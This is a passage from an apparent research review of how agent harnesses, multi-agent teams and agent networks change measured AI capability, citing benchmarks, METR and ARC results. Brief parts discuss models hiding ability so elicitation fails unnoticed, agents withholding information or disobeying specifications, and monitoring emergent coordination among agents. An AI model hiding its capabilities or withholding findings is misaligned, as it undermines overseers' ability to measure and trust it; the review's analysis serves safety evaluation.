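SWE-bench resembles the tasks that developers train on, and both sides agreed that messier work might be different. One participant discussed Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, and AI Village, where agents pursue open-ended goals on their own computers. Agents in both make errors that the participant saw much less often in Claude Code, which has had far more work on its harness and more training for its tasks. Anthropic's report on Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop, also attributed many of the model's mistakes to a need for better prompts and business tools. Others replied that models are worse at using a graphical interface than at coding, so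 a higher error rate proves little. The comparison with Claude Code also doesn't separate the effect of a better harness from the effect of more training.

The detailed reply to Alfour offered a way to limit the damage without settling this. Take the model's performance on tasks it was trained for, and conservatively assume that better elicitation could bring messy tasks up to that level but no further. If S is a measured time horizon and B is the best that any harness could achieve, then:

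$$\frac{B_{\text{messy}}}{S_{\text{messy}}} \le \frac{S_{\text{trained}}}{S_{\text{messy}}}$$

For example, if an agent has a five-hour horizon on trained tasks and a half-hour horizon on messy ones, better elicitation could lengthen the messy-task horizon at most tenfold. This limit holds only if the measured result on trained tasks is close to the best possible and the model has no more hidden ability on messy tasks than it shows on trained ones.

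The first condition has already failed at least once. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, upgraded the harness, environments and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. The benchmark tests bug fixing, which is among the most typical tasks models are trained on. Because Epoch made these changes together, the harness may account for only part of the increase, but anyone who had used the old scores would have set the bound too low.

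Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made a larger revision. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates horizons for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For publicly available models as of March 1, with a budget similar to the cost of human labour, it puts the 50% horizon between a month and several years. That was around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected about four times. The agent writes tests and keeps improving its work against them, so an occasional bad decision does little lasting harm. The 90% horizon is much shorter. The estimate is rough because he based it partly on his own trials and demonstrations. However, *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) later reported that agents were completing week-long programming tasks on MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and METR,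 though not its hardest ones.

This makes the bound much less useful. The longest horizon METR had measured in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff. Multiplying that horizon by 20 gives 100 hours, which raises the possible gain in the example from tenfold to two-hundredfold. The inequality may still be true, but a bound that loose offers little reassurance. Greenblatt attributes most of the difference from METR's results to the kind of task, and thinks real limits of the models hold them back on METR's tasks. Even so, a conservative bound has to use the highest result on trained tasks, which is now very high.

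A new harness wouldn't necessarily bring messy tasks anywhere near that level. A commenter on Greenblatt's post attributes the longest results mainly to how easily the tasks can be split among workers who know little about the whole. Many messy tasks don't divide this way. Greenblatt's own trials also support this doubt. His system completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects, but made only between a few days and a bit over a week of progress on a hard AI research task. Better prompts and orchestration fixed much of the models' tendency to skip parts of a job. The biggest remaining obstacle on his small research projects was the models' poor judgment, and he thinks judgment is improving substantially more slowly than general agentic ability. This is good evidence that the model sets the limit, at least where the work depends on judgment.

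The second condition is harder to test. Developers can only train on what they can score or demonstrate, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a model might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating people. Another participant in the LessWrong debate suggested that elicitation methods will probably fail on sufficiently advanced models, and that the failure could begin gradually and look like ordinary mistakes. The participant tentatively presented this as a new argument. If it's right, the scores on trained tasks could also be too low, and comparing them with scores on messy tasks wouldn't reveal the problem.

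### Shrinking gains

If the model sets the limit, the gain from an elaborate harness over a plain one should shrink with each new model, at least on the kinds of tasks that developers train models on. Engineers should be able to delete old instructions without lowering scores. An older model in the best harness should rarely beat a much newer one in a plain harness, unless the older model uses far more computation.

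Greenblatt, however, thinks harnesses are becoming more important for very large tasks, those that would naturally fill at least a third of the context window, and will matter more for the next generation of models. McAteer lists coordinating several agents among the things that models may absorb next. If both are right, the gains from harnesses on large tasks would grow for a while, then shrink once developers train models to coordinate agents themselves.

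## The view that networks of agents could cross a threshold

The first two views are about how much the model or harness contributes to a single agent. The third is about what could happen once large numbers of agents, built by different people, can find and pass work to one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear in such a network while no single agent in it has reached that level. They call this patchwork AGI.

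Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four agents producing a financial report. Agent A runs the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. None of them could have produced the report alone. A developer who built such a system deliberately could add safeguards along the way. The researchers worry more about a system that nobody plans, which people might not immediately recognize.

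### What such a network needs

The agents need complementary skills. Harnesses help produce these, because a builder who adds domain knowledge and a fixed sequence of steps can make an agent better in one field and worse in others. Cost also leaves room for specialists, because businesses often choose a cheap model that is good enough over the best one available.

Tasks also have to reach the right agent. Suppose a network has ten specialists, each able to do every task in its own field and nothing outside it, and a job needs five of these fields in turn. If the software that assigns the work picks the right specialist half the time, the network finishes about 3% of such jobs. At 95% accuracy, it finishes about 77%, although no specialist has improved. Tomašev and colleagues think a smarter orchestration framework could make the transition sudden in roughly this way. They think it could also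 be gradual, as skills accumulate, and might not need a central coordinator if agents can look one another up or buy one another's services.

Shared protocols make this possible between agents with different owners. MCP connects agents to outside tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with each other. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

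A network of agents can cross the threshold only if delegation is also cheap. If connecting an agent costs more than its work is worth, the network stays sparse. Electricity and information technology spread slowly at first because firms had to reorganize before they benefited. But if standards bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero, the network could become dense faster than anyone builds safeguards.

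Testing one system could not detect patchwork AGI, so Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new combinations produce new capabilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. They accept that there may be no clear moment when it arrives. They would also count a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hires people for narrow or physical jobs, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

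The idea of spreading general capability over many systems is older than agents built from language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called it "comprehensive AI services". Developing new services is itself a set of tasks that AI could automate, and Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) equate this automated development with general intelligence. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described agents as useful products of this process, not as central to it. Tomašev and colleagues put much more weight on agents and the exchanges between them. Drexler revisited *Reframing Superintelligence* four years after its publication and thought its conceptual model fit reality quite well, even though language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

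The patchwork hypothesis rests partly on the premise that individual agents have uneven abilities, which has quickly become less secure. Tomašev and colleagues support it by citing time horizons below three hours for most models, but METR had already measured about five hours for the best model by January 2026. As single agents become capable of more tasks, a network has less to add, and general capability might arrive in one system first. The economic argument would still hold, because a cheap specialist can be worth using even when a frontier model could do the same job. But the network would then mainly save money, without doing anything its best member couldn't.

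### A model of the transition

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives the threshold a mathematical form. Agents meet in pairs, and each chooses Go or Defer. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. The baseline without roles is the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each agent goes half the time at random and neither can gain by changing only its own odds. Agents average 2.5 each in this equilibrium, compared with 4 each in pairs that always take opposite roles. The difficulty is deciding who takes which role when nobody assigns them.

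In the model, each agent carries a record of its past choices, which slowly fades. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of how their records compare. An agent that seems to rank higher goes, and one that seems to rank lower defers. The choice then enters the agent's record. A small accidental difference therefore makes an agent slightly more likely to go next time, which enlarges the difference, while fading shrinks it. For one kind of situation, the balance between the two is

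$$\Lambda = \frac{2\beta}{\gamma}\cdot\eta\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\sigma}\cdot u$$

Here β is how strongly choices affect the record, γ is how fast the record fades, η is how well an agent works out its role from the signals it receives, σ is the noise in those signals, ρ is the correlation between the ranks of paired agents, and u is the strength of the convention that links rank to role. Differences die out if Λ is below 1, and roles sustain themselves if it is above 1.

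Suppose a platform pairs agents at random, so ρ is 0, and that Λ is 0.8. The platform then starts pairing the highest-ranked agents with the lowest-ranked ones. This moves ρ close to −1, which doubles Λ to 1.6, and the population crosses the threshold. The agents' own abilities haven't changed, so a capability test of any one of them would give the same result before and after.

Puelma Touzel also derives a "cognitive floor". Even with the best possible pairing and u set to 1, roles can't last unless η is greater than σγ/4β. But the platform can set the noise, the fading and the strength of the record, and a clearer signal or a longer memory would lower the floor. The model therefore doesn't provide a fixed minimum ability that a population needs to organize itself.

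Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily produce a large gain at once. With one kind of situation, the two roles start close together and move apart as the feedback strengthens. With many kinds, the pattern depends on the relative strength of their conventions. If all the conventions are equally strong, every role appears at the same point, so no earlier role gives a warning. If each convention is weaker than the last by a constant factor, the roles appear one at a time in a predictable sequence.

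Someone monitoring the whole population could detect the transition before it happened. Below the threshold, the variance of the agents' records grows in proportion to 1/(1 − Λ), so it increases fivefold as Λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But they would need access to the records, and conditions would have to change slowly enough for them to measure the variance. Puelma Touzel notes that the platform's operator has no incentive to grant access or keep the changes slow.

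This is a theoretical model, supported by simulations of its own equations and not by experiments with language-model agents. It makes several strong assumptions:

- The population is effectively infinite, and each agent has a great many encounters, with a new partner drawn each time. A lasting network of contacts is left for an extension.
- Partners always gain by doing different things. The model excludes tasks on which they gain by agreeing.
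- Agents present their records truthfully and take the action the signal favours, so only noise causes mistakes.
- The kinds of situation are fixed from the start and overlap little, and no new conventions can arise.
- Random influences on the records are equally strong in every direction and don't grow with the feedback.
- The limits on how strong the conventions can become are imposed, because the basic equations don't produce any.

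Puelma Touzel warns that language models depart from rational choice in ways that have no such compact description, so the theory shouldn't be expected to fit them without modification. The step from roles to capability seems even less secure. Coordination raises an agent's average payoff by at most 1.5 per encounter over the random equilibrium, and nothing in the equations represents solving a harder task. Puelma Touzel assumes that the coordinated population is the one in the patchwork hypothesis, and cites cases of agents organizing themselves through message boards, including the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The model makes it plausible that coordination could cross a threshold that single-agent tests miss, but it gives little reason to think that general capability would follow.

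### Teams on six benchmarks

Experiments on real tasks are less encouraging for the third view. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralized team, a coordinator divides the work and reviews the results. In a decentralized team, members debate until they settle on an answer. A hybrid team combines a coordinator with some direct messages between members.

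Kim and colleagues ran these five architectures with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model had been withdrawn before they ran two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. They kept the prompts and tools the same and gave each team the same total budget as the single agent, so a team couldn't score higher just by using more computation. The percentages for teams in this table are changes from the single agent's average score.

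| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across web pages) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
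| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The best result came from centralized teams on Finance Agent, which raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. The small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mean little, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks there.

The records of the runs explain the extremes. In financial research, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines what they find. A single agent working through the same sources in order didn't search widely enough. In PlanCraft, a single agent can look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see.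 Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up budget they needed for reasoning.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict each configuration's score. Its cross-validated R² was 0.373, so it explained about 37% of the variation in held-out scores. A simpler version using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so measurements of coordination added very little. The full regression is more useful for choosing an architecture, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on capability alone. Those configurations came from the same benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting scores on a new kind of task is much harder.

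They report that teams tend to score lower than a single agent once that agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. They call it their most robust finding, but its statistical support is weaker than that suggests. The effect that passes all their checks is that configurations score higher on tasks where the single agent scores higher, which is expected. The evidence that extra agents help less on those tasks is only suggestive after a correction for testing many effects. WorkBench is also an exception to the rule, since decentralized teams improved slightly there on a single-agent baseline of 63%.

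Teams also seem to do worse for their effort when a task involves many tools. Splitting a fixed budget among agents leaves each one less capacity to use the tools. The single agent took about 7 turns on average, the centralized team 28 and the hybrid team 44. Like the 45% rule, this pattern is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones, where the coordinator can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams had an average failure rate of 63%, compared with 53% for a single agent. The independent design leaves out any vote or selection among the answers, so its poor results aren't evidence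 against systems that make several attempts and use a reliable checker.

### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at what goes wrong inside teams. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts analysed records of agents' runs to identify 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled records on a larger scale. The collection has 1,642 records from seven frameworks, by the count in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The failures fall into three groups, illustrated here with hypothetical mistakes in the invoice repair:

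| Group | Example of a failure | In the invoice repair |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task specification | Asked for a small fix, the editing agent rewrites the whole program |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information | A subagent finds the same bug in a second file and doesn't report it |
| Verification | A checker approves wrong output | The reviewer accepts the edit without testing 29 February |

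Handoffs are a particular weak point. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a later classification of handoff failures that includes missing data, references that shift in meaning, corrupted messages and gaps in capability. All four would matter in an open network, where the agent that receives a task may know nothing about the larger job. Agreement between agents can also mislead. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports examples from forecasting experiments. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence.

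Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models won't be enough to remove all these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organization. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion in support of building redundancy into the system. The conclusion directly challenges the view that the model sets the limit, but the taxonomy alone can't establish it. A better model may well ask for clarification more often or check its work more carefully. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to three models and found that the most accurate one consistently had fewer failures. Cemri and colleagues also tried clearer roles and different orchestration, but these changes alone were insufficient, as *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) recounts.

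A catalogue of failures also can't show how often teams succeed despite the same mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, analyses only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, and says its taxonomy needs validation in open deployments.

### From small teams to open networks

The team experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the third view, in which adding agents is enough. Large networks would also have to divide work whose steps depend on one another, and they could lose information at more handoffs. If a network did become much more capable than its members, it would probably do so first in work like financial research, where agents can search separately and combine their results.

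The experiments provide much less evidence about complementary skills. Agents in a team shared the same basic design and differed only in model size and role prompts. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in 13 configurations on BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralized teams scored 2 points higher. Mixing stronger and weaker general models is a poor test of a network of specialists. If only one agent has access to a company's records, for example, the others can't replace it by reasoning better.

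The teams tested were also much smaller than the hypothesized networks. The biggest had nine agents, and the best size varied with the model and architecture. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72. Extending their formula to a thousand agents gives about 400,000 turns for one task, which would be unworkable. However, the formula comes from small teams whose members or coordinator communicate with much of the team. In a network with good routing, each agent might communicate with only a few others, and the number of turns could grow far more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues' hypothesis is conditional on good routing and low-overhead delegation, so extrapolating from teams that lack them can't refute it.

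These benchmark teams also work on separate tasks, without the lasting records through which roles develop in Puelma Touzel's model, so they could fail to show a transition even if the model were right. Puelma Touzel proposes a more direct experiment that gives language-model agents persistent memories, tasks that reward complementary roles and some way to see one another's standing. Researchers would slowly strengthen the feedback and check whether roles appear at the predicted point. To test the patchwork hypothesis, they would also have to check whether the population then solves tasks in many fields that no member can solve alone, even when given the population's total computation. Finance Agent shows a large gain from coordination in one field on a fixed budget, which makes a narrow version of the hypothesis credible, but the general version remains speculative.

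## How much a new harness changes the score of the same model

Since 2025, researchers have run many comparisons that change the harness but keep the model fixed. The results range from no detectable difference to gains of more than 35 percentage points. The studies started from very different harnesses, which explains much of why the large gains seem to support the view that composition creates capability and the small ones the view that the model sets the limit.

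### Large gaps on a public leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, with 21,730 runs for about $40,000. For most benchmarks they used a specialized harness that other researchers had built for that kind of task. On three benchmarks they also ran their own "generalist" harness, which keeps the same tools and prompts for every task. On one of these, SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the specialized harness was SWE-Agent, which gives the model a custom shell for editing code. SWE-Agent beat the generalist harness in 11 of 12 comparisons.

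The team has since added newer models to the public leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the generalist harness. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the generalist harness. The table shows six models that ran in both harnesses.

| Model | Higher score | Cost | Lower score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | $506 | 34% | $128 |
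| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61% | $1,351 | 42% | $478 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 50% | $248 | 2% | $32 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | $163 | 12% | $58 |
| o3 | 46% | $483 | 0% | $586 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | $394 | 2% | $52 |

Most of these scores come from a single run of 50 tasks, so they are noisy. Two runs of Opus 4.1 in the same harness gave 54% and 68%. Noise can't plausibly explain a 34-point gap, but some of the lower scores look like the result of malfunctions. A difference in design is unlikely to explain why GPT-4.1 fixed 22 of the 50 bugs in one harness and only one in another. The o3 run that solved nothing cost more than the one that solved 23.

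Gundlach, Brown and colleagues re-analysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models in 2026. They found that switching from the generalist harness to a specialized one sometimes gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the largest savings could equal roughly two years of progress. However, they measured the savings between curves that join the best results in each harness, so the two points they compare may belong to different models. When Kapoor and colleagues compared runs of the same model, the generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 cases.

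Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether harnesses or models explain more of the variation in scores. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, then added either the model or the harness to the prediction. Adding the harness improved the fit more. They acknowledge that many of their results depend on using the generalist harness as the baseline. Cost also depends partly on the model, since providers charge different prices, so including it first may understate how much of the variation models explain.

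Their scale matters too. They converted each score p to its logit, because a gain from 94% to 95% often represents more ability than a one-point gain near the middle:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit scale stretches differences near zero. GPT-4.1's gap between 2% and 44% becomes 3.65, while Sonnet 4.5's gap between 34% and 68% becomes only 1.42. Runs in which the harness hardly worked can therefore strongly influence the result. The analysis shows that the choice among these particular harnesses mattered a lot, but it is weak evidence that harnesses generally matter more than models.

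### Fourteen points or twenty-eight

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to select a flattering comparison afterwards. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of five models and three harnesses:

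- a plain ReAct loop;
- a planner-actor-rater harness, in which one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts with tools, and a third reviews progress;
- a plan-then-execute harness, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2, where it scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness. These scores exclude runs that hit a fault in the connection to Anthropic's API. The fault mainly affected the two structured harnesses, where about a fifth of Opus's Level 2 runs never finished. The primary analysis counts unfinished runs as wrong answers, which reduces the gap from 28 points to 14.

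It is unclear which figure is better. Counting a connection fault as a wrong answer penalizes the structured harnesses for something unrelated to their design. But the fault arose when the model fetched web pages, so excluding those runs may remove some of the harder browsing questions from the structured harnesses' averages and not from ReAct's. In the primary analysis, the Level 2 gaps for the other models were 20 points for Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 10 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5.

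The harnesses also had different tools, although the original plan called for identical ones. ReAct had a web browser that stays open between steps, while the structured harnesses had web search and a text editor. Starace notes that only the comparison between the two structured harnesses isolates the effect of architecture. For Opus, those two harnesses had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds), so the gain could come from the tools or from the planning step that both harnesses have.

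Architecture still affected other models' scores when the tools were equal. Gemini scored 86.0% on Level 2 in the plan-then-execute harness and 75.2% in the planner-actor-rater harness, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. On Level 1, Gemini scored 84.3% with plan-then-execute, but Haiku scored only 22.6%, clearly worse than in either of its other harnesses. Starace also switched off reasoning mode for every model to save money. Making a model plan first may well help less when it already reasons before it acts.

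### Small gaps between working harnesses

METR tested whether the harnesses that developers sell would lengthen the time horizons it measures for their models. In February 2026, it compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, one of METR's own harnesses. Before each action in Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts than the ReAct loop and Triframe, and their developers have optimized them for their own models.

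METR used a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times from random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about the same as a coin flip. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe looked better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A noisy experiment could give these same percentages even if the harnesses differed moderately, so METR concludes only that the difference probably isn't huge. To rule out obvious faults, it read the records of tasks on which the commercial harnesses did unusually badly, and re-scored answers that the grading program had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. It also gave each model the same token budget in both harnesses. When it repeated the Claude Code runs with four times as many tokens, the horizon barely changed.

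The commercial harnesses may have done no better because people usually check on Claude Code and Codex while they work, whereas METR's tasks involve no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering the user further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, found that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks extra prompting against giving up early could improve both harnesses moderately.

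In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that harnesses differed little in accuracy but greatly in token use. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three free harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With either model, pass rates differed between harnesses by at most 8 percentage points (four tasks), and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same with both models. For example, OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at verification or run out of turns.

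Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a difference of several points, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 of its coding tasks. One harness was mini-swe-agent, and the other two added structured tools for reading, searching and editing. For two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six comparisons between harnesses was statistically significant, and that difference was 1.7 points. Across all three models, the task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in one of the other harnesses.

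The model explained nine times as much variation as the harness in this experiment, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the harness far more important in a grid of the same size.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for the model in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games solved.

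ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, calls the two harnesses the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter adds two features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary. Neither feature gives the model new tools or information about the games.

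OpenAI had explained why this matters two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to make sense of the game again at each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the company's explanation.

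ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. Each run cost about $17,000 to $23,000 in the Provider Adapter and about $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
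| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures compare one harness at maximum reasoning effort with the other at high effort. At equal effort, the gap between them ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 points at low effort. More reasoning mostly raises scores in the Standard harness and barely changes them in the Provider Adapter. The extra thinking at each turn may make up for the thinking lost from earlier turns, but that doesn't explain why Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

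The model also accounts for part of the 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score by about 55 points, more than Astra gained from the change of harness. After OpenAI turned on both features, Sol still scored far below Astra on the public games.

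ARC Prize now reports both scores, using the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to test a model with the features its provider built for it. The higher score is more relevant to what an agent built from the API could do, since OpenAI uses the same features in its own products and recommends them to API developers. The lower score underestimated what such an agent could do, and a developer could remove most of the gap by changing how the harness handles the model's memory.

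### Why the results disagree

The size of a gain depends on what the weaker harness lacks as well as what the stronger one adds, as the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. Their minimal harness did not compress the history, retry failed tool calls or run any checks. The improved version added compression, retries and shorter tool descriptions. The full version also had the model check itself at every step, detected repeated actions, and could return to an earlier state. They ran each combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

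| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The full harness beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points, but the improved one by only 1.5 to 9. The harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were all finished tools that people already use, so each had less room to improve on the others. Zhang and colleagues also stopped each run after 50 steps, while Hu and colleagues allowed 250. The lower limit may have favoured harnesses that waste fewer steps.

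Software faults can create a score gap between harnesses or hide one. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. Since the generalist harness almost always scored lower on SWE-bench Verified Mini and several models scored close to zero, faults probably inflated the gaps there. In Starace's study, the fault affected the better harnesses and roughly halved the gap for Opus.

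Unequal budgets are a less satisfying explanation. Sonnet 4.5's better run on SWE-bench Verified Mini cost about four times as much as its worse one, and GPT-5's cost almost three times as much, so some of the gain may come from doing more work. But a run can also cost less because the harness breaks down early. In other studies, more computation didn't raise scores. Starace's ReAct loop averaged 22 tool calls on Level 2, while the structured harnesses made fewer than nine, yet ReAct tended to score lower.

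A specialized harness may also contain information about the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the leaderboard's specialized harnesses may not generalize beyond their own benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues excluded a harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, from their analysis after discovering that its prompt included actual test examples. Several of the published gains that Zhang and colleagues collected come from developers who improved a harness while testing it on the same benchmark they used to measure the gain. One such effort raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%, but the harness did less well when the developers paired it with a different model.

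How well a harness fits the model can matter as much as how well it fits the task. The clearest case is CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The leaderboard team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the team's usual harness, and 78% in a Claude Code harness submitted by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The team then corrected eight grading errors and removed an impossible task, which raised the score to 95% without any change to the harness. The Claude Code run also cost about half as much as the CORE-Agent run, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*. The older Opus 4.1 scored higher in CORE-Agent (51%) than in Claude Code (42%).

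The team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hinder more capable models. METR also tested Opus 4.5 and found no advantage for Claude Code, which counts against a general benefit from tuning. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) later tested Opus 4.5 on a revised, 39-task version of the benchmark. The model scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, a general coding harness. Because the tasks had changed, this score isn't comparable with the original 42%, but it suggests that CORE-Agent can get good results from the model.

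In that study, the two harnesses had equal totals but gave different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. CORE-Agent fixed problems directly 49% of the time, compared with 82% for Codex, and failed many tasks because its workarounds didn't work.

Some reported gaps may be mostly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks, once each, and found that changing the harness moved one model's score by 26.7 points, or four tasks. If every task were a coin flip, the best and worst of four identical harnesses would differ by about 27 points on average. Chance would probably produce a smaller gap than that, because some tasks are reliably easy or hard. The ReAct loop came last for all three models, but if the harnesses were equal and the results independent, one of the four would still come last for all three about one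 time in 16.

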